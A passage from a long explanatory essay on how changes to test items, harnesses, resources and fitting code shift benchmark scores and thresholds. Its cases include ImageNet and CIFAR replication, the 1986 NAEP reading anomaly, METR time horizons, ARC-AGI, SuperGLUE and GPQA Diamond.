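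Suppose a company had permitted only models that scored at least 75% on the original set. ResNet-152 would have passed comfortably, but no model would have passed on the new set, where the best score was 72.2%. ResNet-152 still scored higher than AlexNet on both sets, so either set would have been enough to compare the two. Rankings are less reliable near the top, where scores are so close that PNASNet fell from first place on the original set to third on the new one.

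The new scores lie close to a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

This line converts the 75% gate to about 63%. It works well for scores near the gate but badly for scores far from it. The weakest system in the results table, an older method called Fisher vectors, scored 35.1% on the original set and 24.1% on the new one, where the line predicts 18.8%.

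Recht and colleagues found a better fit on the probit scale, which stretches percentages near 0 and 100 much as log-odds do:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{original}) + v$$

Here Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The authors describe a simple world in which this relationship would hold. Each model has a fixed skill, the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty. Then

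$$u=\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad v=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

where 1 is the original set and 2 is the new one. If both sets have the same spread of difficulty, *u* equals 1 and every model moves by the same amount on this scale. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration and not as the true explanation, but it shows how a test could become harder for everyone without changing the order.

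The newest models lost slightly less than the older ones. If adaptation to the old images had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. The authors therefore concluded that the new images were harder, although they couldn't rule out that adaptation had inflated every model's score by a similar amount.

They also tried two other ways of choosing images from the same pool. When they required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, average accuracy was only 3.2 points below the original. When they took the ten most frequently selected images in each category, it was 2.1 points above the original. They had checked the labels in all three sets by hand, and a reader would have no obvious reason to prefer one set to another. Yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points between them, as much as the range across nearly all the convolutional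 networks in the study.

In a small experiment that they call a first step, Recht and colleagues found that average human accuracy was about the same on the original CIFAR-10 images and the new ones, even among the images that were hardest for models. If this holds more widely, using the models' results to convert a human ceiling to the new test would make it several points too low, as in the earlier example of the visual puzzles.

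### Why the new images were harder

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the fall in accuracy to how Recht and colleagues had matched the images. About ten workers judged each image, so its measured selection frequency depended partly on chance.

Their analogy is a pile of coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins. Suppose someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads all ten times. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips. Similarly, an unclear photograph can get a high selection frequency because the workers who saw it happened to be generous. ImageNet's own images had already passed a similar filter, so a high score for one of them was more likely to be accurate.

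In a simplified version of the problem, Engstrom and colleagues describe the true selection frequencies in the unfiltered pool with a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β. If *n* workers judge each image, the matched set behaves like a mixture:

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;\text{ImageNet-like} \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;\text{unfiltered}$$

When α and β both equal 2, about 29% of the new set is effectively unfiltered with ten workers, and 9% with 40. The share stays above zero for any finite number of workers.

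Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image in the new set and a sample of the original ones. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. In the earlier measurements, the new images had scored slightly higher, 73% to 71%. Both figures rose partly because the team hired workers with better records. That probably had little effect on the difference between the sets, because the workers couldn't tell which set an image came from.

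Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how models would have scored if the two sets had truly matched. Reweighting the new images by their remeasured frequencies cut the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. But the new frequencies also contain some random error, which leaves some of the same bias. A standard correction called the jackknife reduced the gap to 4.6 points, and a fuller statistical model reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The original data also support the explanation, since the gap grew from 12 points to 14 when they repeated the matching with five judgements per image instead of ten.

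The 3.6-point estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, though it changed little when the authors varied the number of parameters. They suspect that bias explains more of the gap than they estimated, because their model doesn't include differences in how readily workers select images. They can't tell whether the rest comes from adaptation to the old test or from other differences between the images.

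Engstrom and colleagues' reply changes the explanation of the fall, but a model that scores 78% on the old set still scores about 67% on the new one, so a gate needs a different threshold on each. Recht and colleagues had found that each point of progress on the old set brought more than a point on the new set. After the reply's correction, the slope is 1.01 with a margin of 0.09, so there is no longer clear evidence that stronger models lose less accuracy on the new set.

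The same bias could affect anyone who refreshes an AI benchmark. Suppose a maintainer wants replacement questions that models answer correctly 70% of the time, and tries a large pool of harder questions five times each. Some questions will reach the target by luck, so the new test will be harder than the trial suggested. The maintainer can detect this by choosing questions with one set of runs and measuring their difficulty with another. Engstrom and colleagues did something similar with the original ImageNet data and found that the judgements used for matching overstated the average selection frequency by two to three points.

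### The reading scores of 1986

Scores can also change when the questions stay the same. In 1986, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the federal school survey, seemed to show that children had become much worse at reading in two years. In *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, Rothman (1988) reports that scores for 9- and 17-year-olds fell so steeply that NAEP's executive director, Archie Lapointe, called the data "unbelievable". The scores of 13-year-olds looked normal, and the publishers of other tests had seen no similar decline. NAEP's staff considered whether the Challenger space shuttle explosion, which happened on a testing day, had upset the children.

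The NAEP reading assessment had changed in several ways since 1984. According to *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988), its staff could rule out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control, but they couldn't estimate the effect of the changes from the data they had.

The Education Department appointed a panel to investigate, and Rothman (1988) describes its findings in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*. The 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the year and had more background questions, and the panel thought these changes might have hurt weaker pupils in particular. It also suggested that the 1984 scores had been unusually high because new graduation requirements had led more pupils to drop out, which raised the average of those who remained. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, argued instead that reading had truly declined,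 partly because schools had moved away from teaching phonics. The majority thought curricula couldn't have changed fast enough to cause a decline.

This argument was impossible to settle with the existing scores. Let *A* be the average score on the 1984 version and *B* the average on the 1986 version, with a subscript for the year in which pupils took it. Then

$$\underbrace{B_{86}-A_{84}}_{\text{apparent change}} = \underbrace{(A_{86}-A_{84})}_{\text{real change}} + \underbrace{(B_{86}-A_{86})}_{\text{effect of the new version}}$$

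Nobody took the 1984 version in 1986, so *A*₈₆ is missing. In 1988, NAEP ran a bridge study that gave both versions to pupils, which let analysts estimate the effect of the new version directly. If that effect was the same in 1986, they could subtract it from the apparent change.

For example, suppose the average was 290 in 1984 and 280 in 1986, and in 1988 pupils averaged 290 on the old version and 283 on the new one. The new version lowers the average by seven points, so seven of the ten points lost came from the change of test and only three are a real decline.

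NAEP published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). It concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, then recovered by 1988, according to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). The large drops probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992) also attributes the drop partly to changes in the order and context of the questions. For 13-year-olds, the uncorrected scores had shown a slight improvement, which the analysis changed to a slight decline.

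The bridge study measured the combined effect of the changes, but NAEP called the results "not fully understood" and again left the 1986 scores out of its report on trends. The authors' best-known conclusion was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended using new questions to measure long-term trends only after those questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

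This is a problem for linking methods that use shared items as anchors. NAEP's technical documentation page *Context Effects* explains that item response models assume the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability and the item's parameters. In practice, the chance also depends on the neighbouring questions, the position in the booklet and the time available. An anchor item that moves from the start of a test to the end may become harder, and an analyst would then mistake the change for a difference in ability. An evaluator who switches from asking a language model questions separately to putting twenty in one prompt takes a similar risk.

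NAEP's solution was to run two assessments. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes how a main assessment could follow changes in teaching while a separate long-term assessment kept the same booklets and procedures. Running both is expensive, and they can give different results. On the 1996 science tests, boys at the 90th percentile outscored girls at the 90th percentile on both assessments, but among pupils aged about 13, the standardised gap was more than twice as large on the long-term test. Kolen suspects that the long-term test's heavier use of multiple-choice questions explains part of the difference, though the two assessments also selected pupils differently.

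Even identical questions can measure different things over time. Kolen describes a question about acid rain that became easier over the years, presumably because of news coverage rather than because pupils had got better at science. In 2004 NAEP replaced many long-term questions, some of them from the 1960s. NCES's *NAEP 2004 Trends in Academic Progress* describes how NAEP ran the old and modified assessments side by side that year, which gave it the data to compare them.

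### METR's change of task suite

An AI evaluator can retest the same model, whereas NAEP has to test a new sample of children each time. One of the clearest recent demonstrations of how revising a test can affect a threshold is from METR. In January 2026, it replaced Time Horizon 1, the task suite it used to estimate models' time horizons, with a revised suite called Time Horizon 1.1. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had scores on the old suite.

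To estimate a time horizon, METR gives a model tasks of many lengths, measured by how long they take a human expert, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete the task, and β controls how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

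METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also revised 53 tasks and, for 26 of them, changed its estimate of how long people take, which could itself change a model's time horizon. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR has measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. METR also switched from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect.

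These are some of the January estimates in minutes, with their confidence intervals:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change | Interval on old suite | Interval on new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 4.0 to 16.1 | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 2.5 to 10.3 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 28 to 94 | 32 to 106 |
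| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 44 to 144 | 58 to 170 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 48 to 165 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 68 to 281 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 110 to 1,268 | 170 to 729 |

These models rank in the same order on both suites, but no single multiplier converts the old estimates to the new ones. GPT-5's time horizon was about 16 times that of the later GPT-4 version on the old suite and 59 times on the new one.

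If a developer had promised stricter security for any model with a time horizon of at least 150 minutes, METR's revision of its task suite would have changed whether the promise applied to GPT-5. The same model had a time horizon of 138 minutes on the old suite and 214 minutes on the new one.

The confidence intervals overlap between 117 and 281 minutes, and both contain the gate of 150, so neither result establishes which side of it GPT-5 was on. The overlap doesn't show that the change was just noise. As METR points out, its intervals describe what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas these two suites share many tasks. Of the original 170 tasks, 155 remained, about two-thirds of them unrevised. Overlapping intervals are a weak test of whether a revision has had an effect, and comparing results task by task would be more precise.

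A developer could make the gate more cautious by requiring the upper end of the interval to be below 150 minutes. GPT-5 would then trigger it on both suites, with upper limits of 281 and 480 minutes. But Claude Opus 4's result would now depend on the suite, because its upper limit rose from 144 minutes to 170. A more cautious gate changes which models a revision affects, but some model will usually be near the threshold.

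### How the revision changed the trend

Trends tolerate errors better than gates do, as the previous section argued, when the error is about the same for every model. Here the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend line became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time of the time horizon fell from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold.

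Part of this difference may arise because METR fitted the two trends to overlapping but different groups of models. The confidence intervals for the doubling times also overlap, at 129 to 211 days on the old suite and 107 to 161 on the new one. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which changes the quantity it is estimating. It still considers the larger suite an improvement. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

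METR hadn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, partly because doing so would have required substantial changes to the software that lets them use tools. To calculate the trend since 2019, it combined the old estimates for these models with the new estimates for later ones. The combined trend has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before.

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the three earliest points are identical in both trends, and points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope. Joining the series also assumes that the old models would have scored the same on the new tasks. The scores of both GPT-4 versions fell by at least a third, so GPT-3.5's might have fallen too, which would have made the long-run trend steeper. METR could have tested this by rerunning a few of the earliest models on the new tasks, but some old models are no longer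 available outside the company that made them. Evaluators who expect to revise a suite would do well to keep runnable copies of their anchor systems, or at least to run those systems on the new tasks before they become unavailable.

### A correction without a new test

In March 2026, METR found that its curve-fitting code mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. This tended to raise the 50% time horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

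None of the models' answers had changed. If GPT-5's estimate had fallen by the full 20%, it would have gone from 214 minutes to 171, still above a gate at 150 but below one at 180. The fitting code is therefore as much a part of the test artifact as the tasks and scoring rules. The error would also have made progress look somewhat faster, because it widened the gap between the estimates for strong and weak models.

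Even with the corrected method, a better model can get a shorter time horizon when it is near the limit of the suite. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model does at least as well as the real one on every task, but its time horizon is 9 hours instead of 12. This happens because one curve has to fit all the tasks. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. A model could therefore drop below a ten-hour gate by getting better at easy tasks.

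The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR left out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, most models' time horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a handful of public tasks in AI research. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, where Claude Opus 4.5 had never succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter. Claude Opus 4.6 would have passed a ten-hour threshold on the full suite but not on the private tasks alone.

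METR handles its versions fairly well. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, labels the two suites separately, lists the March correction by date and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. But old numbers are still easy to pick up by accident. An FAQ answer on the same page gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is the estimate from the old suite.

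### The same tasks in a different harness

METR wanted to know how much of the change in its results came from moving to Inspect, so it ran some models in both harnesses. For three of them, it did this on both task suites. The time horizons are in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
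| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

This design separates the effect of the tasks from the effect of the harness. For o3, the new tasks raised the time horizon in both harnesses. Changing the harness lowered it by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones, so a conversion between harnesses worked out on the old suite would have been misleading on the new one. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 both had significantly higher success rates in Vivaria, and METR thinks Vivaria's prompts or tools suited them slightly better. On the new tasks, METR found only very minor differences.

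METR concludes that the harness explains a relatively small share of the changes between its two suites, but even a small share can determine whether a model crosses a gate. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, so it would have crossed the 150-minute gate only in Inspect. The difference wasn't statistically significant and could be due to chance, but it would still have changed the developer's decision.

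METR doesn't require the same harness (supporting software) for every model, so its procedure for choosing one is part of the test. It tries each new model on a small set of development tasks and chooses the harness that suits the model, which should reduce unfair failures.

### The same harness with more memory

The computing resources available during a test can change the score even if the tasks and harness are identical. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of resources. The score with no limit differed from the score under the strictest limit by six percentage points, the gap described earlier.

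At the strictest setting, the system stopped any task that exceeded the recommended memory, even for a moment. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut this to 2.1%, but the model's score changed by no more than chance would explain. Most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.

Between three times the recommended resources and no limit, errors dropped by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost four. The model could now install large software packages and run tests that need a lot of memory, so it solved problems it couldn't solve before. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a standard set of data-science tools and run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

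Tight limits therefore favour models that need few resources, while loose limits favour models that use extra resources well, so the choice of limit could change a ranking as well as whether a model passes a threshold. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in several of its own models, though its size varied, and hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems.

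Anthropic recommends that benchmark maintainers specify two resource limits for each task, the amount they guarantee and the higher level at which they stop the program, and set them close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. It also advises readers to be sceptical of leads smaller than three points unless the setups match. A gate's owner could be equally sceptical of a model that passes by two points on an undocumented machine.

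### Two harnesses on one day

The largest effect came from switching between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses described earlier. ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results in both harnesses on the same day in September 2026. The model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter.

At every level of reasoning effort, the model would have passed an 80% threshold in one harness and failed it in the other, so the choice of harness mattered more than the reasoning effort.

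Both scores are correct. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions because it doesn't rely on features that one company designed for its own model. But if users can run GPT-6 Astra with the adapter's kind of memory, a gate meant to rule out danger should use the higher score, because a low score in a weaker harness is poor evidence of what those users could make the model do.

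## Cases where a ceiling from one test set was read beside a score from another

The experiments above changed the test on purpose to measure the effect. In several well-known comparisons between people and AI systems, the people and the systems answered different sets of items, and nobody tested how much this mattered.

### SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE is a 2019 collection of ten tests of English language understanding, each with a human baseline. It now matters mainly as history. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced where the human scores came from. On seven of the ten tasks, people had answered only part of the test set, while the systems answered all of it. The table shows five of the tasks, with the highest score among the five leading systems at the time:

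| Task | Items people answered | Items systems answered | Human score | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 100 | 3,245 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 500 | 3,000 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 300 | 1,400 | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| ReCoRD (reading comprehension) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
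| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 166 | 166 | 81.8 | 89.6 |

People answered about 3% of BoolQ, 17% of RTE and 21% of WiC. The best systems scored above the human baseline on six of the ten tasks, and by 2023 humans ranked eighth on the overall leaderboard. Many researchers concluded that the systems were superhuman and that some of the tasks were solved.

The 100 BoolQ questions were a random sample, so the human score is unbiased but imprecise. Its standard error is 3.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 95%. The best system's 92.4% is well inside that interval, so its lead could reflect which 100 questions people happened to get. People's lead on WiC could also be due to chance, since their interval there runs from about 75% to 85%. On RTE the interval is roughly 91.5% to 95.7%, and the best system scores just above it.

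The two biggest leads in the table are on ReCoRD and MultiRC, where people answered the whole test set, so mismatched items can't explain them. Declerck and colleagues suggest other reasons. ReCoRD's crowd workers earned about $3.60 an hour and may not have tried hard. Some of MultiRC's answer keys contradict themselves. On a question about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as wrong. A system can learn a dataset's quirks from training examples that a person taking the test may never have seen.

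The human scores are also calculated differently. The RTE score comes from a majority vote of five people on each item, while the WiC score is the average of individuals' scores. Suppose five people are each right on 80% of items and make their mistakes independently. Their average score is 80%, but their majority vote is right 94% of the time. Real people tend to get the same items wrong, so the gain is smaller. Still, the leaderboard labels both figures "human", even though a system that beats the average person may lose to a panel of five.

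The organisers selected people as well as items. On six of the tasks, they admitted only crowd workers who scored at or above the median in a training round. This is a reasonable choice, but it means these baselines describe the better half of the workers who tried, after some practice, rather than everyone who tried.

The easiest way to get a matched comparison for BoolQ would be to rescore the systems on the 100 questions that people answered. That would remove the mismatch but leave most of the imprecision. If the human and system results on each question have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls only from 3.2 points to 2.9. A lead of 3.4 points would be clearly more than chance only with roughly 300 shared questions.

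Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing each person's answers, which would let anyone apply the same voting rule to every task. They conclude that there is no real evidence of superhuman performance on these tests, but say they can't claim the opposite either, because nobody has run the comparison properly.

### Random subsets and selected subsets

When a score comes from a random subset, its error shrinks as the number of items grows, and the confidence interval gives a fair idea of the error's size. A selected subset introduces a bias that more items won't remove and that the confidence interval doesn't include.

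Declerck and colleagues describe how Nangia and Bowman looked at only the items in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, on which all five human annotators agreed. This widened the gap between people and systems by more than three points on average, in people's favour. On some tasks, the systems scored lower on the unanimous items than on the full test set, although the full set contained more ambiguous and mislabelled items. Declerck and colleagues think the systems had learned peculiarities that the training and test items shared.

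It is hard to say which set gives the fairer human ceiling. Requiring agreement improves the set by removing items where people lose marks because of unclear instructions or a faulty key. It also inflates the human score by removing items that people find difficult. The score alone can't show how much each effect contributes, and collecting ten thousand unanimous items instead of a hundred would only give a more precise estimate of the combined effect.

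A human ceiling from either the full set or the unanimous items is usable if the systems answer the same items. Comparing the human score on the unanimous items with a system's score on the full set is misleading. GPQA Diamond has a similar problem, except that the human answers helped decide which questions were in the test.

### GPQA Diamond

GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 448 questions on which experts who had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting problems they identified in retrospect. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, despite spending more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access.

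Evaluators usually test models on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, but often quote the expert accuracy from the wider set. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, from a company that tests AI models independently, introduces the 198 questions with 65% accuracy for experts and 34% for non-experts. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a public library of ready-made evaluations, gives 65% for experts in its summary but 69.7% in the notes under its Diamond results, where it credits the figure to the benchmark's paper.

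The choice of expert figure affects how the models compare with the experts. In the Inspect Evals results from December 2025, GPT-5.1 scored 65.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9%. GPT-5.1 is level with the experts by one figure and 4.5 points behind them by the other, but its standard error is 3.4 points, so its score is compatible with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is ahead of the experts by either figure but below the adjusted 74%.

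None of these figures is clearly the right one for Diamond, because of how its questions were chosen. According to Zollicoffer and colleagues, a question qualified only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts answered incorrectly. Under that rule, the checking experts would score 100% on Diamond even if some of their answers were lucky guesses, so the 69.7% can't be their score unless the actual rule was looser. It may come from other experts or other questions, and Inspect Evals doesn't specify which.

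A useful ceiling would be the score of fresh experts, who had no part in choosing the questions. Let *p* be the chance that a randomly chosen expert answers a particular question correctly. If two experts answer independently, the question passes the first condition with probability *p*², so the expected score of a third expert on the selected questions is

$$\text{fresh experts' score} = \frac{\operatorname{E}[p^3]}{\operatorname{E}[p^2]}$$

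where E is the average over the wider set. If every question has a *p* of 0.65, fresh experts score 65% on the selected questions too, because the selection only picked the questions where two experts were lucky. But suppose experts have a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the other half. The average is still 65%, but the selection keeps 81% of the easier half and only 16% of the harder half. Fresh experts would then score about 82%.

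In this invented case, the same questions have three expert scores: 65% borrowed from the wider set, 82% from fresh experts, and 100% from the experts who selected the questions. An evaluator who used the 65% figure would report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats experts, even though fresh experts would score about ten points higher than the model.

The second condition complicates this calculation because questions that most non-experts get wrong are probably harder for experts too, which would lower the fresh experts' score. The condition also lowers the non-experts' score by construction, so 34% is probably too high for Diamond. Selecting questions that experts get right and non-experts get wrong widens the gap between the two groups by raising the experts' score and lowering the non-experts' score.

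The exact expert figure matters less for the newest models. GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' results with 96.3%, which is above every expert figure except the 100% that the selection guarantees. But the figure still matters to anyone who uses "expert level on Diamond" as a threshold or wants to know when models first overtook experts. A model that scored 70% is above expert level if the right figure is 65%, but 12 points below it if the right figure is 82%.

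New experts could answer all 198 questions under stated conditions to provide a matched comparison. A cheaper option is to keep the 65% figure and run the models on exactly the questions it was measured on. Models and experts would then face the same questions, though these would probably include some flawed ones that the selection had removed.

### ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, offered a Grand Prize for an open-source, highly efficient system that scored 85% on a private set of tasks while staying within the competition's limits.

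In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 took a different set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports its results on 100 semi-private tasks and 400 public ones, at two levels of compute:

| | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private set (100 tasks) | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public set (400 tasks) | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Cost per semi-private task | $26 | $4,560 |

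The 87.5% score and the 85% threshold belong to different test sets, so comparing them doesn't show that o3 passed the gate. It also doesn't show that o3 overtook people, even if 85% is taken as the human level.

OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the $10,000 spending limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard and took first place there. Its score of 87.5% used about 172 times as much compute and exceeded the limit. Neither score met the conditions for the Grand Prize, because OpenAI hadn't released o3 as open source, the higher score was far from efficient, and o3 hadn't been tested on the private set.

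Even if the two sets were equally difficult, 100 tasks would be too few to show that a system scoring 87.5% would solve more than 85% of such tasks in the long run. The 95% confidence interval for 87.5% runs from about 81% to 94%. A system with a long-run rate of 85% would score 87.5% or higher about a quarter of the time.

The sets may also differ in difficulty. With six samples per task, o3 scored seven points higher on the public tasks than on the semi-private ones, and would have passed an 80% gate only on the public set. That difference could be chance, or the public tasks could be easier or more familiar. ARC Prize reports that a large ensemble of competition entries scored 81% on the private set, but gives no score for o3 on that set or for the ensemble on the semi-private set. Without a system scored on both sets, the 81% and o3's 75.7% don't show which of the two was better at the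 puzzles.

Reading 85% as a human baseline has even less support. The o3 announcement gives the figure as a condition for winning a prize, not as a measurement of human performance. To use it as a baseline, a reader would need to know who took the test, which tasks they saw and how long they had. ARC Prize described o3 as "arguably approaching human-level performance" on these puzzles, but also said that o3 was not artificial general intelligence because it still failed some very easy tasks.

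The direct test would be to run o3 on the private tasks within the competition's limits, but o3 runs on its developer's servers, so the tasks would no longer be private. ARC Prize could instead run the competition entries on the semi-private set as anchor systems. If they scored about the same on both sets, o3's scores of 75.7% and 87.5% would be easier to compare with the 85% gate, although the difference in compute would remain.

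### When only the easy answers come back

Four months later, OpenAI released a different o3 model from the one ARC Prize had tested, and the tested model became known as o3-preview. The released model was tuned for chat and other products, and had less computing power. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training tasks, but hadn't trained the released model on ARC-AGI directly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the new o3 scored 41% on the same semi-private set at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. A customer who relied on the 87.5% would have been judging the released model by the preview's score on that set.

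At high reasoning effort, the scores covered an accidentally selected subset of the tasks, because many runs timed out or failed to return an answer and the tasks answered first tended to be the ones the model could solve. o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. The smaller o4-mini answered 29 and got 89% of those right, compared with its score of about 42% on the full set at medium effort.

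o4-mini's 89% covers only the 29 tasks it answered, 26 of them correctly. If the missing answers counted as wrong, o4-mini would score 26% and o3 30%. Without that context, comparing the 89% with the 85% gate would suggest that a small, cheap model had passed it and beaten o3-preview's best score. ARC Prize kept both models' results off its leaderboard and said the percentages were at best upper bounds on what the models could do at that setting.

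Counting every missing answer as wrong unfairly penalizes a model when the connection failed, but treating missing answers leniently rewards it for giving up on hard tasks. The owner of a gate has to choose a rule before the test. ARC Prize counted the seven missing answers in o3's medium-effort run as wrong. Leaving them out would have raised the score from 53% to about 57%, a much smaller difference than at high effort.

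### Two ceilings measured on the same items as the score

Two papers from 2026 show more careful ways to use a ceiling. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, studies cartridges, which are small trained memories that let a language model answer questions about a document without rereading it. The usual ceiling is the score of the same model with the whole document in its prompt. Shepard compared the two on LongHealth, a test about fictional patients' medical records, using three sets of items:

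| Items | Whole document | Cartridge | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set of 200 | 78.0% | 55.0% | 23.0 |
| 149 chosen without looking at any method's results | 94.6% | 65.1% | 29.5 |
| 156 that the model answers correctly with the whole document | 100% | 64.7% | 35.3 |

The cartridge is the same in every row. Shepard describes the selection in the last row as the usual practice. This selection guarantees a ceiling of 100%, much as Diamond's selection rule does for the experts who checked its questions. The gap is 5.7 points larger than with the independently chosen items, nearly all because of the higher ceiling. Chance may explain part of the difference between the first two gaps, since both sets are small.

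Shepard does not apply the 23 to 29.5 points from these measurements as a correction to results on other material, although a method that falls 30 points short of the whole-document ceiling might be doing as well as any cartridge could. Most of the paper's other experiments use invented texts, on which nobody had trained a cartridge, so there is no second reference score to compare. The model also answers 98.5% to 100% of the questions about these texts when it has the whole document. Shepard uses the correction only as a warning that gaps measured against the whole document tend to look too large.

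Even on the medical records, the cartridge's score depends on its token budget. The score on the same 149 items rises from 65.1% with 1,024 tokens to 83.2% with 8,192, and the gap shrinks to 11.4 points, although the larger cartridge saves little space. A reused ceiling would therefore need to match the resource budget as well as the items.

Shepard includes an experiment that tests whether a model will accept a correction to an outdated document. The experiment uses only questions that the model gets wrong from the outdated text and right from the corrected one, so the floor is 0% and the ceiling is 100%. Shepard calls the score a "rescue rate" and warns that it isn't comparable with ordinary accuracy. A model that scores 34% has corrected about a third of the answers it got wrong from the outdated text, and might score much higher on unselected questions.

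*The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, 2026) calculates a separate ceiling for each question. O'Hare built a system that looks up relevant text in a knowledge base and adds it to a language model's prompt. He tested it on 510 questions and scored each answer by the share of expected names it contained. Across ten models, the average score was 0.265 without the added text and about 0.92 with it, which looks like a large improvement.

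O'Hare then asked what score the added text would get if someone handed it in as the answer. For question *i*, the copy ceiling and the model's score are

$$c_i = \frac{\text{expected names found in the added text}}{\text{all expected names}}, \qquad r_i = \frac{\text{expected names found in the answer}}{\text{all expected names}}$$

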